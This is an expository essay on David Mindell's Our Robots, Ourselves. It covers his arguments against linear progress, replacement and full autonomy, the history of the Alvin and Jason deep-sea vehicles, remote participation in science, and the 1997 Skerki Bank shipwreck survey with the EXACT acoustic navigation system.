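# David Mindell on undersea robots and human presence in Our Robots, Ourselves

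## Mindell, his book and the three myths of autonomy

David Mindell's *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015) is about how people work with robots in the deep ocean, the high atmosphere and outer space, where the human body cannot survive unaided. Mindell is an engineer and historian of technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He argues that robots change what people do, and where and when they do it, without making people unnecessary. He disputes the common view that each generation of machines needs people less than the last and that some future one will not need them at all.

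Mindell came to robots as an engineer. In *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries* (2015), an excerpt from the book published in *Scientific American*, he recalls walking into the Deep Submergence Laboratory in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in the summer of 1988 to look for a job. He had just earned degrees in electrical engineering and literature at Yale. The laboratory was part of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, and one of its founders was Robert Ballard, the scientist best known for discovering the wreck of the Titanic. Mindell joined as a junior engineer and went on to develop sonar navigation systems, which use sound to determine an undersea robot's position.

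Mindell earned a doctorate in the history of technology from MIT in 1996 and took a teaching post there the same year. He has since written histories of the ironclad warship Monitor and the computers of the Apollo moon landings, and has kept going to sea as an engineer. The publisher's note on *Our Robots, Ourselves* credits him with more than thirty oceanographic expeditions, while MIT's profile, *David A. Mindell*, gives "more than 25".

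Viking published the book in October 2015. In a talk about it at Google that month, Mindell went through its four settings: the deep ocean, spaceflight, remote warfare with the Predator aircraft, and airliners. The book begins with the sea because Mindell started there, as a young engineer designing computers and instruments for deep-ocean robots. He was surprised to find that the new machines were changing what it meant to be an oceanographer, and this led him to study the human side of machinery.

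### Three kinds of vehicle, and degrees of autonomy

Mindell sorts vehicles into human, remote and autonomous. NOAA Ocean Exploration's *Submersibles* divides undersea craft the same way. A human-occupied vehicle carries people inside it; Mindell shortens the term to "human", which he uses in place of the older "manned". The best-known undersea example is Alvin, which takes a pilot and two scientists to the seafloor. A remotely operated vehicle, or ROV, carries nobody. People on a ship steer it through a cable while watching what its cameras show. Jason, the robot Mindell worked on, is an ROV.

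An autonomous underwater vehicle, or AUV, has no cable. Researchers design its route and mission before the dive, launch it, and download its data once it is back on deck, as NOAA Ocean Exploration explains in *Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*. Oceanographers still use all three kinds of vehicle. The US National Deep Submergence Facility (NDSF) runs Alvin, Jason and an AUV named Sentry as a single fleet. Alvin returned to service in July 2026 after an overhaul, with US Navy certification to dive to 6,500 metres.

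In *Our Robots, Ourselves*, Mindell uses "remote" to describe only where the operator's body is. The mental work of flying a craft from a distance can be nearly identical to that of a pilot sitting inside it. He still considers the difference significant, because people attach great cultural weight to whether a body is present and what risks it faces. His clearest example is fighting a war from thousands of miles away, where the soldier's task may be similar but the experience is different.

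Autonomy is harder to define, partly because engineers mean several things by it. A spacecraft designer may use the word for the onboard processing that manages the vehicle, as distinct from planning the mission. Mindell reports that in MIT's engineering courses it mostly means path planning, or getting from one place to another in reasonable time without hitting anything. AUVs are called autonomous because they have no cable, but their engineers consider them only semiautonomous because they are out of contact only some of the time. Mindell's working definition of autonomy is a human-designed means of turning data sensed from the environment into "purposeful plans and actions".

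Mindell regards the difference between automation and autonomy as a matter of degree. Some engineers draw a firm line between them, saying that an automated machine steps through a fixed procedure while an autonomous one works out what to do. On Mindell's view, a craft that holds a constant depth by measuring and correcting it is less autonomous than one that picks its next survey site from its own readings. A vehicle's autonomy can also change within a single mission or between missions. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI) built a hybrid craft, Nereus, that swam free to survey wide areas and worked on a cable when scientists wanted samples. The question of whether Nereus "was autonomous" therefore has no single answer, which is roughly Mindell's point about the word.

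### The three myths

The myth of linear progress holds that people first do a job in person, then do it remotely through a machine, and finally hand it over to autonomous robots. Mindell uses the political scientist Peter W. Singer to represent this view. Singer wrote that policymakers and "the technology itself" were both pushing humans out of the loop. Mindell replies that there is no evidence that this is a natural evolution, and that technology does not push people anywhere. He finds that human, remote and autonomous vehicles are evolving together, each affecting the others. For instance, uncrewed aircraft cannot enter national airspace without changing the job of piloting crewed ones, and new robotic methods for servicing spacecraft changed how astronauts repaired the Hubble Space Telescope.

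Mindell had once shared this belief. He told an audience at Google that in the late 1980s he and his colleagues were convinced that "the world was moving from human, to remote, to autonomous". That did not happen undersea, partly because communications improved too. Engineers had expected fully automated submersibles to be the next step, but sending a craft off alone became less attractive once people could exchange even a few messages with it on the seafloor. In MIT News' *Robots and us* (2015), Mindell said that submersibles "are more effective when they have even a little communication" with the people monitoring them. If he is right, a technical advance can make a fully autonomous machine less useful than one that stays in contact with people.

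The myth of replacement holds that machines take over human jobs one for one. Mindell calls it a modern version of the "iron horse phenomenon". People first imagined railroads as a substitute for horses, but trains were poor substitutes, and railroads succeeded when people learned to do entirely new things with them. He also cites human factors researchers, who study how people work with technical systems and find that automation rarely just mechanizes a task. It tends to make the task more complex, and it often adds to the workload or shifts it to somebody else. On his account, the people who run the Mars rovers have learned to do a new kind of field science with them, rather than using them to copy what a geologist does in the field.

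Mindell's argument does not require that machines never displace anything. In *Mid-Ocean Ridge Exploration with an Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* (2007), Yoerger, Bradley and colleagues, the engineers who built an early deep-sea AUV called ABE, wrote that AUVs "have begun to replace these other vehicles for mapping and survey missions", meaning submersibles, towed instruments and ROVs. The same passage also describes AUVs as a complement to those craft, since a ship can do other work while the AUV is away. The myth is about people, who can move to different tasks when one vehicle takes over another's mission, so evidence about vehicles alone will not settle it.

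Mindell rejects the myth of full autonomy, the idea that robots can operate entirely on their own. He grants that automation takes over parts of tasks and that machines can respond to their surroundings by themselves for certain periods. But he argues in *Our Robots, Ourselves* that a machine with no human direction at all would be useless, because nobody could give it a purpose or get anything back from it. "Only a rock is truly autonomous," he writes, though he then qualifies even this, since the rock's environment formed it and put it where it is. He expects any apparently autonomous system to have a "wrapper of human control", made up of the people who plan its work, supervise it and interpret what it returns. The system also contains its designers' intentions and assumptions. Even when software acts in ways nobody could have predicted, it stays within limits its makers imposed.

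Working engineers use "full autonomy" in a much narrower sense. Yoerger and colleagues write that ABE "commonly operates with full autonomy", by which they mean that after launch the vehicle completes its mission without human intervention, often too far from the ship for sound signals to reach. Mindell accepts that as a description of a dive, but he objects to considering only the period between launch and recovery, because that leaves out everyone who worked on the vehicle before and everyone who reads its data afterwards.

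### Four questions in place of one

Mindell proposes asking where the people who work with a machine are, who they are, what work they do and when they do it. He thinks the usual questions, whether the machine is manned or unmanned and whether a human or a computer controls it, obscure most of what is interesting.

The question of place is about where people's bodies are, since their minds can travel to the seafloor or to Mars through data. Knowledge gained that way differs from knowledge gained by living somewhere, and which kind a profession prizes affects its members. The question of which people are involved is about skill and status, because a new technology changes the task, and so changes who can do it and who counts as a proper member of the trade. Mindell wonders whether an oceanographer has to like living on a ship, and whether someone who uses a wheelchair can explore Mars. As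 for what people are doing, he describes a common shift from physical work to watching a display and then to exercising judgment, which requires attention and patience rather than strength.

The question of time is the least familiar, and it counts most against the idea of full autonomy. A pilot at the controls acts in real time. Someone commanding a craft on Mars may wait twenty minutes for the order to arrive and twenty more to see the result. A programmer may act "months or years earlier". Mindell suggests that we can think of a craft that lands "automatically" as under the control of the programmers who wrote its instructions, though he admits this stretches the ordinary notion of control. He compares operating such a system to cooperating with a ghost.

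Scientists used the undersea vehicle ABE to look for hydrothermal vents, which are hot springs on the seafloor. *Autonomous and Remotely Operated Vehicle Technology for Hydrothermal Vent Discovery, Exploration, and Sampling* (Yoerger, Bradley and colleagues, 2007) describes software that let ABE change its own route during a dive. ABE first covered the site in a regular grid and kept lists of the temperature and chemical readings that most suggested vent water. A program grouped those readings by location and scored each group for how worthwhile a second visit would be. ABE then went back to the places with the highest scores. Nobody on the ship chose those places, but people had decided, perhaps months before the ship sailed, which readings would count as promising and how to weigh them. During the dive, the vehicle applied their judgment to seafloor they had never seen. Mindell cares less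 about whether this is called the machine's decision or the programmers' than about recognizing that the programmers played a part in it.

### The argument as premises

Mindell tells stories and seldom sets out his reasoning in steps. Drawn together from the opening chapter, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People working in extreme environments adopted robots and automation earlier than people elsewhere, because human beings cannot exist there on their own.
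2. In those environments, as robots moved out of the laboratory to where lives and real resources were at stake, people tended to add human approvals and interventions to govern the robots' autonomy.
3. The social and technical forces in those environments are not fundamentally different from those in a factory, an office or a car. They appear there in condensed form, and so are easier to see.

He concludes from these that as similar machines spread into ordinary life, human knowledge and presence will become more important, though in unfamiliar ways.

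The argument depends mostly on its second premise, that people add controls as a machine gets nearer to real use. This is a historical claim that could have turned out false, whereas the first premise, that some human wrapper surrounds every machine, is close to true by definition once programmers and data analysts count as part of the wrapper. Mindell presents the second premise as an empirical finding. "I'm not arguing this from first principles," he told MIT News. "There are 40 years' worth of examples." One of them is the Apollo computer, whose engineers first imagined an interface with two buttons, one to go to the moon and one to come home. The astronauts ended up with a rich set of instruments and controls. Another is the Predator. Its developers envisioned an aircraft that could fly without any human assistance, but it came to need hundreds of people to operate, as Mindell said in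 Robohub's *On the future of human-centered robotics* (2017).

The third premise is an argument from analogy, and undersea cases cannot establish it by themselves. Mindell relied on it in 2015 when he argued that cars should not become fully self-driving. He was more cautious in the Robohub interview, where he said that the history of technology "does not predict the future" but shows patterns that a historian can ask about, such as the taming of autonomy in real human settings.

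Mindell recommends the "perfect five" instead of full autonomy. The term refers to level 5 on a scale from 1 (fully manual) to 10 (fully automated), which he takes from the MIT engineer Tom Sheridan. At that level, a person stays in control and can turn automatic functions on and off as the situation requires. He thinks such a machine is harder to build than one at level 10, because its behaviour has to make sense to the people around it. He calls the broader ideal "situated autonomy", meaning autonomy designed to fit the people and settings it serves.

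Mindell does not deny that machines are intelligent or might become so. He claims that "such machines are not inhuman", because people made them for human purposes and go on working with them. A more capable robot would therefore count against his argument only if it left people with less to do, or nothing.

Each myth has an undersea case that could support it. The history of Alvin and Jason tests the first myth, because if progress were linear, Jason and its control van should have made Alvin obsolete. At Skerki Bank in the Mediterranean in 1997, Mindell saw an ancient shipwreck from a submarine and then surveyed it with Jason, which tests whether the robot simply took over the submarine's job. The AUVs are the hardest test for him, because ABE and the REMUS 6000 vehicles that found the wreckage of Air France flight 447 worked on the seafloor for hours at a time with no one steering them.

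## Alvin and Jason: from the submersible's window to the control room

Robert Ballard knew Alvin well by the time he began to argue for robots. In 1977 he helped lead the expedition that used it to find the first known hydrothermal vents, near the Galápagos Islands, as he recounts in *The History of Woods Hole's Deep Submergence Program* (2000). In 1981, in *National Geographic*, he proposed exploring the seafloor from a ship. The ship would tow a sled, Argo, on a fibre-optic cable, and a small robot, Jason, would leave the sled to look more closely while people watched through its cameras, an arrangement he called telepresence.

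Ballard (1993), in *The JASON Remotely Operated Vehicle System*, described the drawbacks of diving in crewed submersibles. An average dive in Alvin gave one or two scientists three to four hours on the bottom. After three or four weeks at sea, each member of the science party had spent nine to fifteen hours there. He also argued that a crewed dive is already partly remote, because nobody can get out. The scientist looks through a small window and picks things up with a mechanical arm. Commands reach the arm almost instantly whether the operator sits in the submersible or on the ship, so for Ballard the only real issue was whether a camera could match the view from the window. Cameras could not do this in the 1970s, but by the early 1980s fibre-optic cable and better low-light cameras had made it plausible.

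The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution set up the Deep Submergence Laboratory in 1982 to build the system, and its engineers finished the sled first. Argo ran on an ordinary coaxial cable because the fibre-optic one did not exist yet. Its lighting drew partly on test cruises in which the engineers had tried out a low-light camera on Alvin. In the summer of 1985, on its second cruise, Argo found the wreck of the Titanic.

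Ballard's team wanted to return to the Titanic in 1986 with a robot that could look inside, but Jason was not ready. They built a smaller prototype, Jason Jr., and launched it from Alvin. Alvin carried people down to the wreck, and Jason Jr. continued down the grand staircase on a tether. The remote vehicle depended on the crewed one to reach its work site, contrary to the myth of linear progress, in which remote vehicles follow crewed ones and displace them.

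### The dispute over Alvin

Mindell recalls "a great deal of tension" at Woods Hole between the people who ran Alvin and those who thought remote presence was the future. He illustrates it with Ballard's *National Geographic* article on the Titanic, which showed only the little robot, and the cover of *Time*, which showed only Alvin. Mindell thinks this is why many people still believe that Alvin discovered the wreck. New England's *Deep Impact*, from late 2025, repeats the mistake when it describes Alvin diving in 1986 "to find the wreck".

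Most oceanographers preferred Alvin at first. NDSF's *The History of Jason* describes a scientific community that thought the robot improbable at best and a novelty act at worst. Between its first launch in 1988 and early 1993, Jason made seven oceanographic cruises, only one of them with a full science mission. Much of this was due to caution, since many oceanographers get one major expedition every few years and Jason's cables and connections kept failing. In May 1989 a storm broke the cable connection and dropped the robot and its carrier into about 900 metres of water, though the team recovered both. Will Sellers, a former Alvin pilot who became Jason's chief pilot, sympathised with the doubters and said he "would have wanted Alvin" with a million-dollar project at stake.

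The *Alvin Review Committee Minutes of Meeting* (1992) from UNOLS, the body that coordinates American academic research vessels, record that no new proposals to use Alvin had won funding for 1992. Fewer dives made each dive more expensive, which put off other customers, and a Woods Hole manager spoke of a "Death Spiral". Jason is unlikely to have caused this decline, because it had barely started scientific work. A National Science Foundation (NSF) official at the meeting suggested other reasons, such as poor organisation in one research project and scientists who had returned from long cruises too recently to have written new proposals.

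Woods Hole responded by merging the two groups. Of the twelve people in the new field team, four would specialise in Jason and eight would work on both vehicles. Every Jason pilot was already an Alvin pilot, and Ballard credited Alvin with shortening the time it took to learn to run the robot. The argument continued in public, including in Travis's *Deep-sea debate pits Alvin against Jason* (1993), published in *Science*. NSF paid for its first Jason expedition in 1996, and by about 2003 scientists were competing for time on a second-generation Jason.

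### How Jason worked

A long cable passes a ship's heaving down to whatever hangs from it, so Jason's designers put a second vehicle, Medea, between Jason and the ship. Medea was a sled weighing about 500 kilograms. A steel-armoured cable seven kilometres long, containing three optical fibres and three copper conductors, connected it to the ship. A lighter cable about 100 metres long, which neither sank nor floated, connected it to Jason. Medea absorbed the ship's motion and left Jason free to manoeuvre. It also carried cameras, which showed the crew Jason and its surroundings from 15 to 30 metres above the bottom. This wider view was useful because a vehicle working close to the seafloor can easily miss a large feature just behind a small ridge.

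Jason had very little computing on board. Mindell calls it "something of a blank slate", able to switch lights and instruments on and off, run its thrusters and do some housekeeping. Even when Jason held a constant depth "automatically", it relied on a computer on the ship for what engineers call closed-loop control. The depth reading went up the fibre, the computer compared it with the depth the crew wanted, and a correction went back down to the thrusters.

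The pilot could decide how much to leave to the computer. Jason's control box had separate switches for automatic heading, depth and horizontal position. In a mode the engineers named "joystick auto", the computer kept the vehicle steady in every direction, and the pilot used the joystick only to set how fast it moved and which way. Ballard considered this essential because Jason's dives would last for days and nobody could fly it by hand for that long. The arrangement is close to the "perfect five" that Mindell prefers to full autonomy.

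### Inside the control van

The crew ran all this from two shipping containers joined together on deck. The navigator, the pilot and, when there was something to pick up, the manipulator operator sat facing the main bank of screens. The navigator's job was the oddest because it included driving the ship. The ship had dynamic positioning, in which a computer controls the propulsion to hold a vessel in a chosen spot. Once this was running, the bridge handed control to the navigator, who could shift the ship a few metres with a keystroke to keep Medea where Jason needed it. A line stayed open to the bridge in case the officers had to take the ship back. Mindell usually stood this watch, and he learned to anticipate when the pilot would want the ship moved.

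The pilot flew Jason with a joystick that commanded seven thrusters. The Medea flyer raised and lowered the sled on the pilot's instructions, and a sonar operator managed the acoustic data. An engineer monitored Jason's systems and chose which pictures appeared on the main screens. The scientists' data logger kept the tapes and wrote a short description of each still image, one every twenty seconds. A watch leader directed the navigator. In Mindell's account, the chief scientist usually sat directly behind the pilot and directed the dive.

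Ballard says the control room normally held eleven or twelve people. Mindell remembers ten or twenty scientists, engineers, graduate students and film-makers in addition to the people at the controls. By either count, far more people watched the seafloor together than could fit inside Alvin.

### Where the sense of presence came from

Jason's crew often felt they were on the seafloor. "That's where I forget about my body," pilot Martin Bowen said of the moments when the system ran smoothly. If somebody bumped Mindell's chair, he could believe for an instant that the robot had hit a rock.

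Mindell credits this as much to the talk as to the pictures, which were of ordinary colour-television quality and which he calls primitive by later standards. People in the van observed, questioned and speculated without a break, and he says this "constant, real-time seminar", combined with the images, carried them to another world. In Alvin people were physically close to that world, but there were only two of them and a pilot to discuss it. He calls this the most fundamental and surprising difference between the two vehicles.

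Mindell's evidence is his own experience and that of his colleagues. Besides changing the number of voices, the van gave people much more time than Alvin did. On its first full science expedition, to the Juan de Fuca Ridge in the north-east Pacific in 1991, Jason spent more than 190 hours on the bottom. Mindell writes that "our minds and imaginations spent days and days there". Some of the familiarity he attributes to conversation may have come from looking at the same places for so long.

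Not all scientists who have worked both ways rank them as he does. Jill McDermott, who studies the chemistry of hydrothermal vents at Lehigh University, told New England that of all her work with different vehicles, "I remember my Alvin dives most clearly", and she believes the stronger memories give her more scientific ideas. Three oceanographers with long experience of Alvin offer a reason in Eos' *An Upgraded Alvin Puts New Ocean Depths Within Reach* (2025). People inside a submersible judge distances intuitively and feel the thrusters and arm move as they collect a sample, which helps them understand currents and the condition of the specimen. One of the three, Anna Michel, is chief scientist of the facility that runs Alvin, though it also runs Jason.

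Others think the window is overrated. Bruce Appelgate, who headed the ship programme at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, told KQED that Alvin's small porthole shows only a few degrees of the scene, while a high-definition camera can pan and zoom. He called choosing a robot "a no brainer". A twelve-hour dive with Scripps's new ROV cost about a tenth as much as using Alvin.

None of this testimony comes from a controlled comparison, and the two sides are partly talking about different things. McDermott describes what one person remembers and can use later, while Mindell describes a group coming to know a place together. Mindell's account supports the claim that people can feel present without being there, and that company helps, but it does not establish that company makes up for everything a person senses on a dive. The biologist Robert Hessler's experience suggests why a scientist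 might want both kinds of experience. Hessler had studied the deep seafloor for years from what dredges brought up. After a single dive in Alvin in 1966, he said, he could close his eyes whenever he lowered a dredge and picture the bottom.

### Did remote vehicles replace Alvin?

If the idea of linear progress were right, Alvin would be in a museum by now. Dudley Foster, who piloted Alvin and managed its team until 2006, told New England that most other submersibles like it "are on a shelf somewhere, if not in a museum". In Mission Blue's *The Last Dive* (2013), Ballard calls telepresence "a paradigm shift" and promises explorers that they will be "home in time for cocktails". The oceanographer Sylvia Earle, who had lived in an undersea habitat for two weeks in 1970, was trying to raise money to keep piloted exploration going and said, "It's obscene that we would let this go."

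Alvin is still in service, though it dives less often than it once did. It made 152 dives in 1991 and has made a little over 100 a year since its last major upgrade. That upgrade let it dive 2,000 metres deeper and raised the share of the seafloor it can reach from 69 to about 99 per cent. NSF paid for the whole overhaul that ended in 2026 and pays more than 90 per cent of the cost of Alvin's science and operations each year, according to WHOI's *Human-occupied submersible Alvin certified to return to service* (2026). By July 2026 the submersible was on its way to survey the wrecks of Quest and Terra Nova in the North Atlantic, as WHOI's *Ocean Insights* (2026) announced.

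UNOLS's *Deep Submergence Scheduling* (2026) gives the days of work with funding for each vehicle, as of May 2026:

| Vehicle | Kind | Days in 2026 | Days in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alvin | Human-occupied | 95 | 57 |
| Jason | Remotely operated | 142 | 153 |
| New medium-sized ROV | Remotely operated | 11 | 89 |
| Sentry | Autonomous | 146 | 94 |

Alvin's overhaul lasted until June 2026, so its figure for that year is lower than it might have been, but the overhaul does not explain why Alvin has the fewest funded days of the four vehicles in 2027. In this fleet, then, work has moved from crewed to remote vehicles, as the myth predicts, but not from remote to autonomous ones. The two remotely operated vehicles have 242 days between them in 2027 and the autonomous one has 94, and people steer the newest vehicle on the schedule.

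Mindell argues against the sequence because he sees the three kinds of vehicle converging. He shows a Woods Hole family tree that starts with Alvin, passes through Jason and a range of autonomous vehicles, and ends with hybrids like Nereus. He also reports that the new software in an Alvin upgrade came from a design for autonomous vehicles. Engineering work on uncrewed craft thus improved a crewed one, which is hard to reconcile with successive replacement. Convergence does not guarantee Alvin a future, however, because a submersible can use technology developed for robots and still lose days of work to them.

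The vehicles also increasingly work together. In 2025 a team from Woods Hole and the US Navy surveyed the submarine F-1, which sank off San Diego in 1917, killing nineteen sailors. Sentry mapped the site with sonar, and Alvin went down with five cameras, according to Woods Hole's magazine, Oceanus (2026). The team used the results to build three-dimensional models of the wreck. During Alvin's sea trials in 2026, engineers tested Deep Venture, a small autonomous vehicle that can scout a site before a dive so that the people in Alvin spend their few hours in the right place. Michel told The Royal Gazette that the first tests of an autonomous vehicle with Alvin took place off Bermuda in 2006.

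### Scientists who stay ashore

Ballard had always meant telepresence to let scientists on land take part in dives by satellite and eventually control the vehicles themselves. In 1990, during a survey of two sunken warships in Lake Ontario, schoolchildren at sites on land steered Jason with a joystick, while the pilot on the lake gave each child as much control as he thought they could handle. Scientists ashore first joined a working expedition in real time in 1993, at vents in the Gulf of California.

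*Remote science at sea with remotely operated vehicles* (2024), a review of expeditions since 2005, is the most thorough account of what followed. In 2005 Deborah Kelley and 21 scientists and students at the University of Washington ran a nine-day expedition to vents in the mid-Atlantic. The delay between ship and shore was about a second and a half. In 2020 the pandemic forced three expeditions off the American west coast to work this way. Some thirty scientists took turns leading 26 dives, mostly from shore, with three data loggers on the ship. The lead scientists reported that they gave up none of their objectives, and specialists who would never have had a place on the ship could direct dives. In 2021 engineers at Woods Hole helped operate Nereid Under-Ice, another hybrid vehicle, while it worked from a distant ship.

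Woods Hole is now building two medium-sized ROVs modeled on Jason, small enough for a modest crew and a fairly small boat. Dwight Coleman, its director of ocean imaging, is developing systems that should let people anywhere on land join a cruise, fix a fault or even take the controls. He told Oceanus that a specialist the project needs sometimes cannot go to sea.

Most of the technology is available, and the review attributes the slow uptake to professional culture, support and funding. Oceanographers value going to sea, and many chose the work for that reason. In a 2014 project, six early-career scientists were supposed to work from shore, but three moved to the ship and a fourth left the shore site a few days into the cruise. Partly because of that experience, the organisers of a 2019 expedition barred the lead scientists from the ship. The team met its objectives, even though the scientists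 ashore could direct the work only through written plans for the first 40 per cent of the dive time. They could still talk to each other because they were in one room.

Scientists scattered among their homes and offices have a harder time. Weather and breakdowns change the ship's schedule, and the new dive time may clash with teaching or childcare. Scientists on a ship don't have to cook or commute, and colleagues expect little other work from them. Those ashore still face these demands, and may have to supply their own screens, software and fast internet connection. Preparation also takes longer, because the people on the ship need written instructions for tasks a visiting scientist would have done. Discussions that would have happened over dinner or in the ship's laboratory now require a scheduled call or a document. If Mindell is right about what made Jason's van feel like the seafloor,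 a faster satellite link will help least with this last difficulty.

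## Skerki Bank, 1997: one shipwreck seen from a submarine and through a robot

In the summer of 1997 Mindell saw the same ancient shipwreck twice, first through the window of a submarine and then through the cameras and sonar of the robot Jason. According to the myth of replacement, Jason should have done the submarine's work with nobody inside.

The wreck lies near Skerki Bank, about seventy miles north-west of Sicily, where two rocky reefs rise almost to the surface. The bank lay on the shipping route between Carthage and Ostia, the port of Rome. Ballard and the archaeologist Anna Marguerite McCann had worked there in 1989. They returned in 1997 with a larger team and the US Navy's NR-1, according to the University of Victoria's *The Skerki Bank Deep Water Archaeology Project, 1989, 1997*. NR-1 was a small nuclear submarine from the 1960s that had once carried out secret missions against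 the Soviet Union.

### The dive in NR-1

Mindell ran the search on one of the submarine's dives. He and Ballard had drawn track lines for it to follow, and Ballard told him to keep to them because a crew that chases every sonar target never finishes its survey. NR-1 moved at about walking pace. Its main instrument was a forward-looking sonar, originally meant for spotting Russian submarines under ice and now pointed down and ahead. In *Our Robots, Ourselves* Mindell writes that it could detect a soda can 3,000 yards away, though in 1997 he gave its range as about 1,000 yards. The sonar displayed only fuzzy blobs, so the crew had to drive over to each one and look, which could take hours.

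About an hour into the dive, the lieutenant watching the sonar noticed a blob a few pixels across, with a dense centre and a fainter ring around it. Rocks do not look like that on sonar. The blob kept its position and appearance as the submarine moved past, which suggested something solid. The lieutenant recommended leaving the track, and Mindell agreed. He felt he had to trust the crew, and he reckoned that if the target was nothing, he could more easily refuse the next request. A vehicle that followed Ballard's instructions exactly would have continued past the wreck, which would have gone unnoticed at least until someone read the sonar record.

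Mindell climbed down to the small windows in the bottom of the submarine's hull, expecting a pile of rocks. In the green light of its lamps he saw more than a hundred ceramic jars in two piles about ten metres apart. The ship's wooden hull had rotted away, leaving the cargo much as the sailors had stacked it. Lead stocks from two anchors marked the bow. The ship had sunk in the first century BC, in water about 800 metres deep, and nobody had seen it since. Mindell writes that he was moved by "the power of physical presence to abridge that time". He named the wreck Skerki D. The crew recorded its position and took photographs. A gale then kept them on the seafloor nearby for almost two days.

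### What Jason added

When the weather cleared, Jason went down to the same site, and Mindell watched from the control van on the ship. He calls the two visits a "natural experiment" that compared the emotional power of being there with the cognitive power of remote presence.

Jason moved very slowly over the wreck along lines a metre apart, collecting photographs and sonar readings. The team learned from these that the site was about twenty metres long and five wide. Many of the jars, called amphoras, sat in small craters that gentle currents had scoured around them over the centuries. Three identical ones lay in a single crater, almost as if lashed together. The seafloor had looked flat from the submarine's window, but the sonar map showed a crescent, only a few centimetres high, that traced the outline of the ship's hull just below the mud.

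As an experiment, this has weaknesses because the two visits differed in more than where Mindell was. Jason went second, its operators knew exactly where to send it, and it carried navigation and mapping equipment that engineers had spent years preparing for such a survey. A crewed submarine can also collect pictures for a map. WHOI's *What a Year!* shows a nineteenth-century wreck in an image that an engineer assembled from pictures NR-1 took in 1995. The hull outline is therefore better evidence for the value of precise surveying than for the value of leaving people out of the vehicle. Some of the awe Mindell felt in NR-1 may likewise have come from discovering the wreck rather than from being there in person.

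### How EXACT located Jason

The survey depended on a navigation system called EXACT, which Mindell had built. Foley and Mindell, in *Precision Survey and Archaeological Methodology in Deep Water*, describe how it works. Brendan Foley was an archaeologist who had joined Mindell at MIT that year. The procedure has five steps:

1. The team measures the speed of sound in the water at the site.
2. It places two or three transponders, battery-powered devices that send and receive sound signals, around the wreck and attaches another to the vehicle.
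3. Several times a second the transponders signal to one another, and the system records the travel times. Multiplying a travel time by the speed of sound gives a distance.
4. A computer finds the vehicle's position from the distances, a method called trilateration. One distance puts the vehicle somewhere on a sphere around a transponder. A second narrows this to the circle where two spheres meet. A third leaves two points, and one of them is normally below the seafloor. With only two transponders, a depth reading can help to fill the gap.
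5. The control computer compares this position with the planned survey line and adjusts the thrusters. Under this closed-loop control the vehicle can hover or follow a line without a pilot steering it.

Sound travelling at 1,500 metres per second takes 20 milliseconds to reach a transponder 30 metres away. To measure that distance to within a centimetre, the system must time the signal to within about seven millionths of a second. It also needs an accurate figure for the speed of sound, because an error of one metre per second would make the 30-metre distance wrong by two centimetres.

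MIT News' *Mindell has role in ancient shipwreck discovery*, from September 1997, compares EXACT with the commercial systems of the time. A wavelength is the speed of sound divided by the frequency, so at 1,500 metres per second the figures are:

| | EXACT | Commercial system |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 300 kHz | 7–14 kHz |
| Wavelength | 5 millimetres | 11–21 centimetres |
| Position fixes | 3 to 5 a second | About 1 every 10 seconds |
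| Typical error | About 1 centimetre | A few metres |

Shorter waves let a receiver time a signal's arrival more precisely, but high-frequency sound fades quickly in water. EXACT therefore worked only in the immediate area of a wreck, while the commercial system covered several cubic kilometres.

The difference was decisive on a site as small as Skerki D. Six twenty-metre lines, spaced a metre apart, span its five-metre width. With an error of three metres, Jason could have been three lines away from where the computer placed it, so it would have photographed some strips twice and missed others. The interval between fixes mattered too. At ten centimetres per second, Jason would travel a metre between fixes from the commercial system, enough to reach the next survey line, but only two or three centimetres between fixes from EXACT.

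A photograph on MIT DeepArch's *Skerki Bank 1997* shows the control van while Jason was steering itself. The pilot has his arms folded, and around him are the navigator, a man from the US Navy and two engineers, one of whom the caption calls the "control wizard". The computer had taken over part of the pilot's job, but the room was still full of people at work. This fits the human factors research Mindell cites, in which automation tends to move work around.

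### From photographs and echoes to a map

Water absorbs light so quickly that a camera must be close to the seafloor, where each picture covers only a small patch. To show a whole wreck, the team must join many pictures into a photomosaic. Foley and Mindell recommend that neighbouring pictures overlap by at least 40 per cent. The camera should move slowly in a straight line, at a constant height, facing the site squarely to limit distortion. The vehicle repeats this in adjacent strips until it has covered the wreck.

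Sources differ on how many pictures went into the Skerki D mosaic. Foley and Mindell give 182, MIT News gives "nearly a hundred", and UNH Magazine's *On the Track of Shipwrecks* says Foley combined "hundreds" into mosaics of the site. Some of these figures may refer to different versions of the mosaic.

An archaeologist can often tell a wreck's age, size and cargo from a mosaic of photographs. The shapes of the amphoras may suggest what they held and where the ship had called. But a computer has to stretch each picture slightly to fit its neighbours, and the errors add up across the site. A flat picture also doesn't record height. Sonar makes up for both problems. A narrow beam sweeps from side to side below the vehicle and measures the distance to the bottom, while other instruments record the vehicle's tilt so that engineers can correct for it afterwards. This produces a relief map accurate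 to a couple of centimetres. The engineers wanted both the map and the photographs because the map has more reliable geometry but less detail.

The team used the finished mosaic to plan what to pick up, then photographed each object and recorded its position before moving it. Jason's pilot put net-like "snowshoes" on the robot's mechanical hands to lift large amphoras, and loaded the amphoras into an elevator that carried them to the ship. The team raised 115 artefacts from the expedition's wrecks.

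### Four hours and seven years

After seeing the maps of Skerki D, one of the archaeologists on board told the engineers that they had done in four hours what had taken him seven years on his last excavation. Mindell adds that no diving archaeologist had ever had so detailed a map. The archaeologist's comparison is probably fair for mapping, but it leaves out a good deal if applied to the two projects as a whole.

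The four hours came after at least eight years of engineering and required a ship, a large crew and a submarine to find the wreck. People then had to study the data. At a conference in 1999, Ballard compared collecting data with these robots to "drinking from a fire hydrant" and said that researchers make some of the most valuable finds months later in the laboratory. McCann and her colleague John Oleson published the final report on the 1997 survey in 2004.

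The largest omission is excavation. Jason could map the surface of a wreck and lift objects from it, but it could not dig the site in layers, as archaeologists do on land or in shallow water. Foley and Mindell acknowledged that engineers had not yet solved robotic excavation. They proposed first using sound to look beneath the mud.

Geologists already used sub-bottom sonar to map layers tens or hundreds of metres below the seafloor. Their instruments typically worked at 2 to 20 kHz with a beam 20 to 30 degrees wide. From three metres up, a 25-degree beam covers a circle about 1.3 metres across, which is far too broad to pick out a jar. Mindell's group wanted to detect objects a few centimetres across within the top one or two metres of sediment, so they built a 150 kHz instrument with a beam 2 to 3 degrees wide. From the same height, that beam covers a circle about 13 centimetres across.

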